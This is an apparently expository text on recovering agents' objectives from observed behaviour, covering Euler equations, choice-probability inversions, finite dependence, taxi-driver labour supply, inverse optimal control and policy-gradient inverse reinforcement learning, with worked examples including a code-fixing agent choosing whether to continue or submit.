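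None of the p-values in the table is below 0.05, so the model passes for this stock index and this measure of spending, but it did not pass in general. Hansen and Singleton also tried other measures of spending and several returns at once, and Chernozhukov and Fernandez-Val report that the J test led Hansen and Singleton to reject the combination of a representative consumer, power utility and rational expectations. *Stochastic Consumption, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Asset Returns* (Hansen and Singleton, 1983) added an assumption about the joint distribution of consumption and returns, which would make the estimates more precise if it were right, but the data rejected this version too.

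Much of the trouble comes from using one pair of parameters to explain several returns. With a single return, β can adjust until the average return fits. No single β can fit the average returns on both stocks and safe assets, so differences in risk must explain the gap. In this model, risk matters only through its effect on consumption, and consumption is very steady. The extra return on stocks divided by its volatility cannot exceed approximately ρ times the standard deviation of consumption growth. Stocks have earned perhaps 8% a year more than safe assets, with a volatility of 16%, which gives a ratio of 0.5. If the standard deviation of consumption growth is 2% a year, ρ has to be at least 25. A consumer with ρ = 25 who doubled their spending would value an extra dollar about 30 million times less than before.

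Few economists believe that. According to Hansen, the rejections led to a large literature on other preferences and on markets with frictions. One influential proposal made consumers much more averse to risk in bad times than in good ones. A formula chosen for convenience can likewise fail for any other agent, even when the agent's choices are sensible, so an observer may want to do without the formula.

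### Recovering the reward without a formula

Escanciano, Hoderlein and colleagues (2020) prove in *Nonparametric Euler Equation Identification and Estimation* that the observer can recover β and the entire marginal reward function without assuming a formula for that function. It may depend on current spending and on other observed variables, such as past spending, which would allow for habits.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose that spending is always either low or high, so the unknowns are the marginal reward at each level, g_low and g_high, and β. For each current level, the observer can estimate how often each level follows and the average return when it does. Multiplying the frequency by the return gives the coefficients of the Euler equations. Suppose they are

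g_low = β(1.2 g_low + 0.1 g_high)

g_high = β(0.05 g_low + 1.15 g_high)

These equations have only two solutions with β below 1, apart from a marginal reward of zero everywhere. In one, β = 0.8 and g_low is twice g_high. In the other, β is about 0.91 and g_high = −g_low, so more spending would make the agent worse off at one of the two levels. If the observer assumes that more spending is always better, only the solution with β = 0.8 remains.

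g is an eigenvector of the matrix of coefficients, and 1/β is the matching eigenvalue. A matrix with n rows has at most n eigenvalues, so there are at most n possible discount factors. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that a matrix with positive entries has only one eigenvector, up to scale, whose entries are all positive.

Escanciano and colleagues extend both arguments to spending that varies continuously. They assume that the Euler equation is correct and that the continuous counterpart of the matrix is *compact*, a technical condition that lets it behave much like a finite matrix. These assumptions leave a finite set of possible discount factors. To get a unique answer, they also assume that marginal reward is positive and impose a condition that holds if any level of spending can follow any other and returns are positive. The data then determine β exactly, but they determine the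 marginal reward g only up to scale, because the Euler equation still holds when g is multiplied by a constant. Ratios such as g_low/g_high and the curvature that ρ was meant to capture do not depend on the scale.

We can identify β from the Euler equation without adding the exclusion restriction needed for Zurcher's buses, because the equation already contains a strong exclusion. The current return may change what the agent does but not its reward from a given amount of spending. The observer also knows the rate at which the agent can exchange spending now for spending later.

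Estimation requires no search over parameters. The observer uses standard smoothing methods to build a matrix with one row and one column for each observation, then computes its largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector. The estimated reward function converges as fast as an ordinary nonparametric regression. Earlier nonparametric methods were much less stable because they used a form of the equation in which small errors in the data could cause large errors in the estimate. If there are two assets, the observer can estimate β from each and test whether the two values agree, much as the J statistic tests surplus restrictions.

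The theory is for data on individual households and does not suit national totals that trend upwards. It also assumes that all households have the same marginal reward function. If half were cautious and half reckless, the method would still return a single function, which might describe neither group.

### When the next period cannot undo the change

All of these results rely on the agent being able to restore its position one period later. It often can't do this when other agents are watching. Suppose a gas pipeline company invests slightly more this year and slightly less next year, so that its capacity ends up where it would have been. If its competitors have already responded to the extra capacity, as they may have, the market will be different for years. The company's first-order condition then involves its payoff in every later period, because the effects on those payoffs no longer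 cancel.

*Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Continuous States and Controls* (Schrimpf, 2010) shows that the observer can still recover the payoff function, but needs more information to do so, namely the discount factor and an estimate from the data of how the state evolves. The observer doesn't have to model competitors' behaviour separately from these transition probabilities, because to any one company its competitors are part of the environment. The payoff function is then the only unknown in the first-order condition, although it appears in both the current period and all later ones.

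To give this equation a unique solution, Schrimpf fixes some of the payoff in advance. In his pipeline example, the unknown is the cost of complying with regulation, which depends on a company's investment, its capacity, how fully it uses that capacity, and a private shock. A company's profit is its revenue minus operating expenses, investment and this cost. The cost is zero if the company does not invest, and one more dollar of revenue always adds one dollar of profit. The observer must also assume a distribution for the private shock. Schrimpf regards this assumption as a normalisation, since the shock can enter the payoff in any way. A further condition, which rules out a second solution, is hard to justify in advance. But it involves only the transition probabilities and the company's observed behaviour, so the observer can check it in the data before trying to recover the payoff.

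These assumptions identify the payoff only for the investments that companies actually make. A company in a given state with a given private shock always invests the same amount, so the log contains no evidence about what another amount would have cost it. Schrimpf solves this with an exclusion restriction. He assumes that competitors' revenues affect how much a company invests, because the company uses them to predict what its competitors will do, but do not directly affect its profit. Two companies in otherwise identical positions will then invest different amounts if their competitors' revenues differ, and the observer can compare what those investments cost.

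The observer can predict a company's payoffs in the current environment without this restriction, but needs it to predict the effects of a new policy, because the company may then choose investments it would never have made before. The restriction would fail if regulators also considered competitors' revenues when deciding how difficult to make an approval. The observer would then mistake a change in the cost of compliance for a change in what the company expected its competitors to do.

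## Discrete choices: using choice probabilities instead of derivatives

The consumers and companies in the last section could always spend slightly more or slightly less. An agent that must either continue or submit cannot make such small adjustments, so a single choice gives the observer only a bound, while an Euler equation requires an equality. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2016) note in *Solution and Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models Using Euler Equations* that economists long thought Hansen and Singleton's method could not be applied to discrete choices for this reason.

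The observer can get around the obstacle by using choice probabilities, which change smoothly even though each choice is all or nothing. Suppose the observer watches many runs in the same state, and the agent continues in 80% of them. If continuing became slightly more attractive, the figure might rise to 81%.

### Making the probability the choice variable

*Euler Equations for the Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2013) rewrites the agent's problem as a choice of probabilities. The simplest case is an agent that cares only about the current step. Continuing brings a reward r and submitting brings 0. Each action also brings an unobserved reward shock, again drawn independently from the type 1 extreme value distribution, with a mean of about 0.577. If the agent takes an action with probability p, its average shock from that action is 0.577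 − ln p, because it takes the action only when the shock is good enough. An agent that continues 80% of the time gets an average shock of 0.80 when it continues and 2.19 when it submits.

With p as the probability of continuing, the agent's average reward is

p(r + 0.577 − ln p) + (1 − p)(0.577 − ln(1 − p))

This is a smooth function of p, and its derivative is r − ln(p/(1 − p)). The derivative is zero at the best p, so r equals ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of continuing. For p = 0.8, r is 1.39 in units set by the spread of the shocks.

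The agent sees its shocks and takes the better action, without having to pick a probability. Aguirregabiria and Magesan prove that this produces exactly the probabilities that maximise the average reward. They add in their 2016 paper that only one set of probabilities satisfies the first-order condition.

For an agent that looks ahead, the log-odds equal the total value of continuing minus the total value of submitting, where each total includes the rewards the agent expects later. Economists call recovering value differences from choice probabilities the *Hotz–Miller inversion*, after a 1993 paper by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller. It also works for other shock distributions, with a different formula in place of the log-odds. The inversion doesn't yet give the observer the reward for the current step, because both values also include those later rewards.

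Aguirregabiria and Magesan remove the future terms using the same approach that the last section applied to a budget. They change the choice probabilities at the current step, then adjust those at the next step so that the agent's own state two steps ahead has the same distribution as before. All later terms cancel, leaving a condition that involves only two adjacent steps.

This can save a lot of computing time. In simulations of firms entering and leaving a market, Aguirregabiria and Magesan found that Hotz and Miller's two-step estimator, which adds up rewards over the whole future, took almost 5,000 times as long as a two-step estimator based on the Euler equation. The Euler-equation estimator had a typical error about a third larger than maximum likelihood, which solves the firm's whole problem. A version that repeats the second step matched maximum likelihood and was still more than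 2,000 times faster.

### Two routes to the same state

The other solution compares sequences of actions directly. It relies on finite dependence, the property that made it easy to recover Zurcher's discount factor. Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit the idea to the economists Peter Arcidiacono and Robert Miller, who introduced it in 2011.

Their argument uses the earlier equation that links choice probabilities to values. Solved for the value of a state, and with the shocks' mean of 0.577 included, it reads

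V = (value of taking action a there) + 0.577 − ln pₐ

for any action a, where pₐ is the probability that the agent takes it. The last term corrects for the fact that a isn't always the best action. If the agent nearly always takes a, having to take it would cost the agent almost nothing, so the correction is close to zero. If the agent rarely takes a, the correction is large. The observer can therefore work out the value of a state from any convenient action, including one that the agent would seldom choose.

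Return to Zurcher, and compare two plans for one bus. He could replace the engine now and again next month, or he could keep it now and replace it next month. Either way the bus has the same new engine after next month, so the rest of the future cancels. If a replacement costs the same whatever the age of the old engine, what remains is

reward of replacing − reward of keeping = ln(p / (1 − p)) + β ln(p_new / p_old)

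Here p is the probability that he replaces the engine this month. If he does, p_new is the probability that he replaces the new engine next month. If he keeps the old engine, p_old is the probability that he replaces it next month.

As an invented example, let p = 0.1, p_new = 0.02, p_old = 0.2 and β = 0.99. The first term is −2.20 and the second is −2.28, so replacing costs 4.48 more than keeping. An observer who ignored the future would use only the first term and estimate the cost at 2.20, less than half of the true figure. That estimate is too low because it misses how a new engine makes Zurcher better off next month, which offsets part of the cost. Aguirregabiria and Magesan get the same equation for a machine replacement problem by treating the agent as choosing the probabilities.

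Replacing an engine is a *renewal action*, which resets the agent's own state whatever it was before. A *terminal action*, such as submitting a patch, ends the problem. Some problems take longer to reset. In several studies of migration, a household's satisfaction depends on where it lived in the previous period but not before that, so two plans need an extra period to reach the same state. In other problems, the two plans differ only in the order of their actions. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule expects to know the same things after reading files A and B in either order, so an observer can compare the two orders.

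For some agents, two plans that start differently never lead back to the same state. Suppose a firm has 100 units of capacity, loses 10% of it each period, and can add either 10 units or nothing. If it adds 10 now and nothing in the next period, it has 100 units and then 90. If it waits a period before adding them, it has 90 and then 91. No later sequence of investments will bring the two plans to the same capacity. Without depreciation, both plans would end at 110. Kalouptsidi and colleagues give constant depreciation as an important case in which finite dependence fails.

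Aguirregabiria and Magesan present their condition as covering a wider class of problems than finite dependence does. But it still needs next-period choice probabilities that can offset a change made now. This example has none, because whatever the firm's capacity is after one period, its next choice cannot take it to a level that it could have reached from the other starting point.

### The continue-or-submit equation

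Submitting is the simplest case, because nothing follows it. Let r be the reward for one more step of work, and fix the reward for submitting at zero. Let ξ (xi) stand for anything else about the step that affects every run alike and that the observer cannot see, such as a slow server. The inversion gives

ln(p_continue / p_stop) = r + ξ + βE[V′]

where V′ is the value of being at the next step with the choice still open. Valuing that next step through the action "stop", which is worth zero, gives V′ = 0.577 − ln p′_stop, where p′_stop is the probability of stopping at the next step. The observer doesn't know what the agent expected p′_stop to be, but can estimate what it turned out to be. Putting that into the equation adds a forecast error, as in the last section, and the result is

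ln(p_continue / p_stop) + β ln p′_stop − 0.577β = r + ξ + forecast error

The left-hand side contains only β and probabilities that the observer can count.

Suppose that β = 0.9, that the agent continues with probability 0.8, and that it stops at the next step with probability 0.3. The left-hand side is 1.386 − 1.084 − 0.519 = −0.217. If the unobserved terms average out to zero, the agent continues at a loss because continuing lets it choose again whether to continue or stop at the next step. That option is worth 0.577 − ln 0.3 = 1.78 at the next step, or 1.60 now.

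The minus sign, however, depends on a convention about the mean of the shocks. The equation uses the usual mean of 0.577, so when the reward for stopping is set to zero, stopping still brings 0.577 on average. Kalouptsidi and colleagues shift the shocks to have a mean of zero, so stopping brings zero on average. The term −0.577β then disappears and the answer is +0.303. Both versions imply the same behaviour, so no log can be used to choose between them. This is again the problem of normalising one action's reward, but it is easy to miss here because the normalisation is part of the definition of the shocks.

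Other conclusions don't depend on the convention. Under either one, an observer who ignored the future would estimate the reward as 1.386, which is far too high. Changing the convention also shifts r by the same amount in every situation, so differences between situations stay the same. For example, if r is 0.5 higher in small codebases than in large ones under one convention, it is also 0.5 higher under the other.

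Treating submission as worth zero is too crude if the agent cares whether its patch works. Suppose instead that submitting is worth b × q, where q is the chance that the patch works, and that each further step costs c. With mean-zero shocks, the same derivation gives

ln(p_continue / p_stop) + β ln p′_stop = −c + b(βq′ − q) + ξ + forecast error

where q′ is the chance at the next step. This is a straight line with intercept −c and slope b, so the observer can estimate both by linear regression. For example, take β as 1, and suppose that the left-hand side averages 0.2 where another step raises the chance of success by 0.10, and −0.2 where it raises the chance by only 0.02. The slope is 0.4/0.08, so b = 5 and c = 0.3. A step has to add c/b = 0.06 to the chance of success to pay for itself, which is the kind of threshold an auditor would want.

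The convention does matter here. With the usual mean of 0.577, c would be 0.88 and the threshold 0.18. The mean-zero version seems better in this example because it makes submitting worth exactly b × q on average. The observer also has to measure q, which may require testing the patch at each step. And q′ contains information that the agent did not have when it chose, so an ordinary regression would be biased and the observer would need an instrument.

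### What the observer must know

To use the equation, the observer needs to know or assume several things:

- how the agent's own state changes with its actions, which the log may show, provided that no unobserved condition affects those changes
- the distribution of the shocks, which must be independent across runs and steps
- the discount factor
- the reward of some action, or a formula for the reward that does the same job
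- the choice probabilities for each own state at each moment, which requires many runs under the same conditions.

The need for many runs can be a serious obstacle. If the observer has 20 runs at each of the two steps in the worked example, the result of −0.217 has a standard error of about 0.64, so it could easily be positive. With 2,000 runs at each step, the standard error is 0.064. Rare actions make the problem worse, because if none of the runs stops at the next step, the estimated probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

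In return, the observer doesn't have to know how outside conditions evolve, how many of them matter, or what the agent knows about them. In the example, these might include server load, the price of compute and changes to the operator's rules. The choice probabilities already reflect these conditions, since all runs at the same moment face the same ones. If every run can detect that a server is about to go down, the stopping probability will rise even though the log contains nothing about the server. Finite dependence doesn't have to hold for outside conditions either, because they are the same under both plans the observer compares. This requires that no single agent can influence them, which rules out Schrimpf's pipeline companies.

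The method has more trouble when the agent knows something in one run that it doesn't know in others. Suppose that in half of the runs the agent has found early evidence that its patch is right, and stops with probability 0.5 at every step. In the other half it stops with probability 0.1. An observer who cannot tell the runs apart sees 30% stop at the first step and 24% of the remainder stop at the second. Continuing appears to have become more attractive, but the rate fell only because the confident runs stopped sooner and made up a smaller share of those remaining. The method can allow for a few hidden types if the observer first estimates separate choice probabilities for each. It cannot handle arbitrary private information that persists from one step to the next, which is a limitation for an agent that learns as it reads.

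Observers can use inequalities to avoid assuming a distribution for the shocks. Eduardo Morales and co-authors, who study exporting firms, compare the path a firm took with the same path altered for one period. The firm must have expected to do at least as well on the path it took. Similarly, an agent's decision to submit puts a lower bound on its penalty for another step. Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that this approach needs far weaker assumptions about the shocks, but gives only a range of parameter values and has trouble with persistent unobserved conditions.

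### A simulated market with hidden quality

To test their estimator, Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated consumers who decide each period whether to buy a durable good. A good the consumer already owns breaks with probability 0.1 per period, and β is 0.95. Owning the good is worth 1 per period, and each unit of price lowers the reward for buying by 0.1. Buying is a renewal action because the consumer ends up with a new unit whether or not they already had one.

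The good also has a quality that consumers see and the observer does not. Sellers charge more when quality is high, so consumers may buy more at high prices. The observer has an instrument, a production cost that affects the price but not the quality. The table gives average estimates over 5,000 simulated datasets, each with 40 markets and 40 periods.

| Method | Value of owning (true value 1) | Effect of price (true value −0.1) |
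|---|---|---|
| Regression without the instrument | −8.62 | 0.14 |
| Regression with the instrument | 1.02 | −0.10 |
| Full model with price as the only market condition | 0.26 | −0.01 |

Without the instrument, the regression implies that consumers like high prices. The full model is an earlier method that requires a complete description of the market. Here the description omits quality, and the model misses most of the effect of price. When the simulation had no hidden quality, so that the description was correct, the full model was more precise than either regression.

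The instrument removes the bias, but individual estimates of the value of owning still had a standard deviation of 0.77, so a single dataset could easily give an answer near zero or near 2. The typical error for this parameter was no smaller than that of the misspecified full model (0.77 against 0.75). For the effect of price, the typical error fell from 0.09 to 0.02. The simulations also gave the estimator the exact choice probabilities, so a real observer would face more noise.

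Observing a few markets for a long time can be more useful than observing many markets briefly. In simulations without hidden quality, most of the variation in production costs hit all markets at once. With 10 markets and 160 periods, the instrument gave an average estimate of 0.98 for the value of owning. With 160 markets and 10 periods, the same amount of data, it gave 0.72. A surprise that hits every market at once pushes the forecast errors in the same direction, so adding markets does not average them out. The same would apply to an observer who ran an agent thousands of times during one unusual week.

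The observer still needs a model of the outside conditions to make predictions, but can build it after estimating the reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used their estimates to predict how far purchases would fall in the long run if prices rose by 1%. The true fall was 1.11%. Estimates from the instrument gave 1.06% on average, even when the prediction treated the hidden quality as constant, although this result came from a much larger dataset. The full model, which left out quality in both estimation and prediction, predicted almost no change.

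### New York taxi drivers

The same authors applied the method to taxi drivers, who face a problem very similar to the agent's. At the start of each hour, a driver decides whether to keep working or stop for the day. The data cover 3,937 day-shift drivers on 209 days in 2013, all Monday to Thursday. Stopping has a reward of zero. The reward for continuing depends on average earnings in that hour, how long the driver has already worked, the weather, holidays and the time of day.

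Most rental agreements require drivers to return the car by 5 p.m. A rough calculation from the average share of drivers who continue in each hour shows why this matters. The discount factor for one hour is almost 1, and the shocks have a mean of zero.

| Hour | Share continuing | Log-odds | Value of being able to choose again | Implied reward for the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 p.m. | 91.5% | 2.38 | 1.58 | 0.80 |
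| 3 p.m. | 79.4% | 1.35 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 4 p.m. | 51.4% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

Going by the log-odds alone, driving becomes much less attractive between 2 and 3 p.m. Most of that fall happens because the shift is about to end, which leaves less to stay for. The reward for the hour itself falls only from 0.80 to 0.63. (These averages mix drivers who have worked for different lengths of time, so they only illustrate the correction.)

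The paper estimates how strongly drivers respond to earnings. Earnings are high when many passengers want taxis, but that may also be when traffic is bad or a street event makes driving unpleasant. A plain regression would then understate how much drivers care about money. To address this, the paper tries two instruments: earnings one hour earlier, and earnings in the same hour of the previous day.

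| Method | Effect of one dollar of hourly earnings (standard error) | Cost of each hour already worked |
|---|---|---|
| No instrument | 0.0036 (0.0020) | $81 |
| Earnings one hour earlier | 0.0067 (0.0035) | $43 |
| Same hour, previous day | 0.0223 (0.0062) | $13 |

The last column shows, in dollars, how much less attractive the next hour becomes for each hour the driver has already worked. It comes from dividing the effect of hours worked (−0.291 in all three regressions) by the effect of a dollar. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find $13 the most plausible figure because drivers earned about $32 an hour on average. They distrust the first instrument because traffic that is bad at 2 p.m. is often still bad at 3 p.m.

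Nobody knows the drivers' true preferences, so we can only check whether the estimate is plausible. It also changes by a factor of three depending on the choice of instrument. Even with the preferred instrument, the standard error allows values from about $8 to $29. Still, the estimate did not require modelling how demand, traffic or weather change over a day in New York.

### When no action resets the state

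Suppose that the agent cannot submit or start afresh, and that every file it reads changes its position for good. The observer can still use the inversion, but now has to value the whole future. With mean-zero shocks and the reward for reading another file fixed at zero, the value of a state follows the equation behind Magnac and Thesmar's result:

V(s) = −ln p_read(s) + βE[V(s′)]

where s′ is the state after reading. If submitting were the known action, the second term would be zero and the calculation would stop there. With reading, V(s′) depends on the state after that, and so on indefinitely. The observer has to know where reading file after file would lead.

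The observer can use the recorded transitions to estimate V. The observer starts with a guess for V. For every recorded instance of reading, the observer then adds −ln p_read to β times the guessed value of the next state. Fitting a flexible function to these sums gives a better guess, and the observer repeats the process until the guess settles. This is a form of *temporal-difference learning*, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt apply it to estimators based on choice probabilities. In 2025, Kang, Hema Yoganarasimhan and Lalit Jain published another offline method that learns from recorded next states without a separate model of the transitions.

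Flexible methods of this kind usually lack reliable confidence intervals, which Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) aim to provide in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They also point out that some questions can be answered without knowing the true reward. If the observer uses ln p as the reward for each action, it differs from the true reward only by a shaping term. It therefore correctly measures how much better one policy is than another in the same environment, judged by the agent's own objective. For the agent that continues 80% of the time, these stand-in rewards, which aren't meaningful individually, are −0.22 for continuing and −1.61 for submitting.

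These methods require the log to contain the whole state, apart from the shocks. Van der Laan and colleagues also assume that the environment's rules stay fixed and that the agent gives every action some minimum probability in every state. A hidden server problem lasting several steps would violate the requirement that the log contain the whole state, because two situations that look the same in the log would have different futures. The estimator used for the taxi drivers can still work if such a problem affects all runs alike, but it requires finite dependence. An observer cannot rely on either method if the agent never returns to a common state and the observer cannot see everything that matters to the agent.

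Many agents face both kinds of choice, such as whether to continue and how many tests to run if they do. Jason Blevins showed in 2014 how to identify models that combine discrete and continuous choices when the observer sees all the relevant states except the shocks. Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that the observer can then combine the equations from the choice probabilities with the ordinary Euler equations.

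## Using the optimality of a whole trajectory or policy

The comparisons so far involve plans that differ for a few steps and then coincide. Control engineers and machine-learning researchers also use first-order conditions to infer objectives, but they allow a small change to affect everything that follows it. Engineers start from a recorded trajectory and need a model of how the environment responds to each action, whereas machine-learning researchers start from a policy and don't need that model if they have a formula for the policy.

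### Inferring the weights from a trajectory

Suppose a cart on a track starts 43 cm from a target and makes three moves towards it, of 21, 10 and 4 cm, which leave it 22, 12 and 8 cm away. The observer assumes that the cart's controller minimised the sum over its moves of q times the squared distance left after the move plus r times the squared length of the move, and wants to find the ratio of r to q.

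If the last move had been slightly longer, the cost of moving would have risen at a rate of 2r × 4 and the cost of distance would have fallen at a rate of 2q × 8. The two rates are equal at the best choice, so r = 2q. A longer second move would have reduced the last two distances, so 10r = (12 + 8)q, and a longer first move would have reduced all three, so 21r = (22 + 12 + 8)q. Both equations also give r = 2q.

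Engineers call this problem *inverse optimal control*, and they often solve it with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for problems with constraints. Let uₖ be the control at step k, such as a motor's torque, and let xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) be the state that results. The cost at each step is a weighted sum of features, ω·φ(xₖ, uₖ), and the observer wants the weights ω. The *Lagrangian* combines the total cost with the dynamics:

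L = Σ [ ω·φ(xₖ, uₖ) + λₖ·(f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) − xₖ) ]

The multiplier λₖ measures how much a slightly higher xₖ would add to the cost from step k onwards, so it plays the same role as V′(W) in the budget problem.

Along an optimal trajectory, the derivatives of L with respect to every state and every control are zero. The observer can calculate the derivatives of f and φ at the recorded states and controls, which leaves only the weights and the multipliers unknown, and the equations are linear in both. If the trajectory is not exactly optimal, no weights will satisfy all the equations. The observer then looks for the weights and multipliers that minimise the sum of squared violations, which is a linear least-squares problem. (Fixing the scale, for instance by making the weights sum to one, rules out the useless answer of zero everywhere.)

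There are alternatives to least squares. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) explain in *Inverse Optimization* that the conditions for an optimum can often be written in several equivalent ways, but these can lead to different measures of fit when the data do not satisfy the conditions exactly.

This approach still requires a model of the environment, although the observer does not have to solve the agent's problem. The observer needed f to calculate how a longer first move would affect the later distances. For the agent fixing a bug, f would have to predict how each action changes the codebase and what the agent learns from that action. The basic method also treats f as deterministic, so unlike an Euler equation, it does not allow for forecast errors.

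### When part of the trajectory is missing

Suppose that the log ends after the cart's second move. An observer who mistakes these two moves for the whole trajectory gets 21r = 34q from one and 10r = 12q from the other. With q fixed at 1, the least-squares estimate is r = 1.54, which is too low. The observer underestimates the penalty on moving because the cart was also trying to reduce a distance that the log does not show.

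We can account for the missing future by adding an unknown, μ, for the benefit, after the log ends, of having moved slightly further. The two equations become 21r = 34q + μ and 10r = 12q + μ. Subtracting the second from the first gives 11r = 22q, so r = 2q whatever μ is. The result is an Euler equation, because it compares the cart's plan with one that moves slightly further at first and slightly less afterwards, reaching the same place after two moves.

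*Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) extends this idea to any differentiable dynamics. The equations for the observed steps form a *recovery matrix* with one column for each candidate feature and one for each state variable. The state-variable columns account for the unseen future. If the rank of the matrix is one less than its number of columns, the observer can recover the weights up to scale. The cart has two features and one state variable, so the rank has to be 2. Each move adds one row, which is why two moves were enough and one would not have been.

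The observer can also use the rank to diagnose problems. If two different sets of weights explain the entire trajectory, the rank stays too low however many steps the observer sees. If the rank reaches the full number of columns, no weights fit, which suggests that the list of features is incomplete.

Jin and colleagues compared their method with earlier KKT methods on a simulated system with two state variables and one control. The true weights were 0.507 and 0.845 on the squared state variables and 0.169 on the squared control. The system ran for 100 steps but moved mostly in the first ten. The earlier methods needed 25 steps of data to find the right weights when the log began at step 1, and 60 when it began at step 3.

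When the log began at step 6 or later, the earlier methods settled on weights of 0.018, −0.382 and 0.924 until the data reached the end of the trajectory. These weights imply an objective that places almost no importance on the first state variable and rewards keeping the second far from zero. The recovery matrix gave approximately the right weights after about 20 steps from every starting point. However, data from a system that has come to rest can't reveal much under any method, because remaining at rest satisfies the conditions for many different weights.

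With noisy data, the matrix nearly always has full rank, so Jin and colleagues check instead whether its smallest singular value is much smaller than the next one. They tested this on a simulated robot arm with two joints and true weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the squared torques. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.00001 to 0.001, the average amount of data needed rose from 65 to 289 out of 2,000 steps, while the average error stayed below 0.2%. At a noise level of 0.0001, adding four irrelevant features raised the amount of data needed from 101 to 414 steps and the error to 0.3%. The noise was small in all of these tests, and the observer knew the arm's dynamics.

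### Noisy recordings

Larger noise creates an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose the observer records the cart's last move many times. The true move is always 4 cm and the remaining distance always 8 cm. The observer measures the distance accurately but logs the move as 2 cm half the time and 6 cm the other half.

With q fixed at 1, the least-squares estimate of r is the average product of move and distance, divided by the average squared move. This gives 32/20, or 1.6, but the true value is 2. The estimate is too low because noise raises the average squared move from 16 to 20, and more repetitions do not bring that average back down. Statisticians call this an *errors-in-variables* problem.

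Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2023), in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, point out that least-squares KKT methods have this bias because the noisy trajectory enters the coefficients of the equations. They correct it by estimating the true trajectory and the weights together. In the cart example, this amounts to averaging the recorded moves before using them, which gives 4 cm and the right answer. One version requires a known noise distribution. The other finds the trajectory closest to the recordings among those that satisfy the KKT conditions exactly.

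The table gives their average errors in the estimated weights over ten repetitions. It expresses the noise as a percentage of the average control.

| Simulated system | Noise | Error with least squares | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and damper | 5% | 2.38 | 0.57 |
| Spring and damper | 20% | 2.89 | 1.05 |
| Vehicle | 5% | 3.20 | 0.29 |
| Vehicle | 20% | 3.18 | 0.98 |
| Blood glucose | 5% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
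| Blood glucose | 20% | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The correction helps in every case, but the proof that it converges to the true weights covers only linear dynamics, linear constraints and quadratic features. The proof also assumes that the noise averages to zero, that the solver finds the global optimum, and that every recording is a noisy copy of the same optimal trajectory. The last assumption may be reasonable for a robot repeating a task, but not for an agent that works on a different codebase each time.

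Noise can also hide a binding limit. When a limit stops a vehicle from turning its steering faster, the first-order condition for steering needs an extra multiplier, which is zero when the limit does not bind. A noisy recording almost never shows a control exactly at its limit. As Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025) note in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, the standard method then leaves out the limit and explains its effects as the vehicle's preferences.

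In the vehicle simulations with 5% noise, the standard method had an average error of 373, although none of the true weights exceeded 10. Replacing the sharp distinction between binding and slack constraints with a gradual one reduced the error to 0.25. The standard method was also sensitive to errors in the assumed dynamics. With almost no noise, its error was 0.00 when the observer knew the vehicle's length and 2.74 when the observer's figure was wrong by up to 5%.

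### Inferring the weights from a policy

An observer who lacks a model of the dynamics can ask instead whether the agent would have done better, on average, with a slightly different policy. Suppose that a formula with adjustable parameters θ gives the agent's action probabilities. Let ψᵢ(θ) be the expected discounted total of feature i when the agent follows this policy. The agent's expected reward is then the sum of ωᵢψᵢ(θ) over all features. If no small change to the parameters would increase it, then for every parameter θⱼ

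Σᵢ ωᵢ ∂ψᵢ/∂θⱼ = 0

The observer can put these derivatives in a matrix D with one row for each parameter and one column for each feature. The condition is then Dω = 0, so the weights lie in the *null space* of D. Pirotta and Restelli (2016) build their method on this condition in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*.

For example, suppose the bug-fixing agent cares about patch quality, saving compute and saving time, and its policy has two parameters. Raising the first makes the agent test more, and raising the second makes it use fewer machines. The entries show how each change affects the expected totals.

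| Change to the policy | Quality | Compute saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test more | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Use fewer machines | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the agent cannot gain by testing more or less, a unit of quality is worth two units of compute. If it cannot gain by changing the number of machines, a unit of compute is worth a unit of time. The weights on quality, compute and time are therefore in the ratio 2:1:1, or 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 if they sum to one.

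The observer can estimate D from complete runs without a transition model. The probability of a run is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so the transition probabilities drop out of the derivative of the logarithm. This gives

∂ψᵢ/∂θⱼ = E[ (discounted total of feature i) × Σₜ ∂ log π(aₜ | sₜ)/∂θⱼ ]

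and the observer can replace the expectation with an average over recorded runs.

Suppose an agent decides only once whether to continue, the probability that it continues is 0.8, and θ is the log-odds of continuing. The derivative of log π is 0.2 in runs where the agent continues and −0.8 in runs where it stops. If quality averages 10 after continuing and 5 after stopping, the derivative of expected quality is 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 5, or 0.8. In effect, the observer compares runs where the agent happened to continue with runs where it happened to stop.

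If an agent always makes the same choice, the observer can't make this comparison. Pirotta and Restelli therefore require a random policy. If the policy is not random, the observer needs a transition model or has to add noise to the actions. The choice must also be random given the logged information. If the agent continued for reasons missing from the log, the two groups of runs would differ in other ways too.

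The observer also has to explain why the agent randomises. If quality were the only feature in this example, the agent could gain by continuing more often, so no positive weight on quality would satisfy the condition. This is not a problem if the agent cannot control the amount of randomness, as in Pirotta and Restelli's tests with a fixed amount of noise in each action. If the randomness comes from reward shocks or an entropy bonus, the observer has to include them in the objective, as in the one-step example from the last section.

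### Unique weights and noisy gradients

The observer can recover unique weights only if the rank of D is one less than the number of features. If the bug-fixing agent's policy had only the parameter for testing, the observer would learn that quality counts twice as much as compute, but any weight on time would fit.

Adding parameters does not help with features that no policy can influence, such as the weather, or with combinations of features that form a shaping term, because changing the policy does not alter their expected totals.

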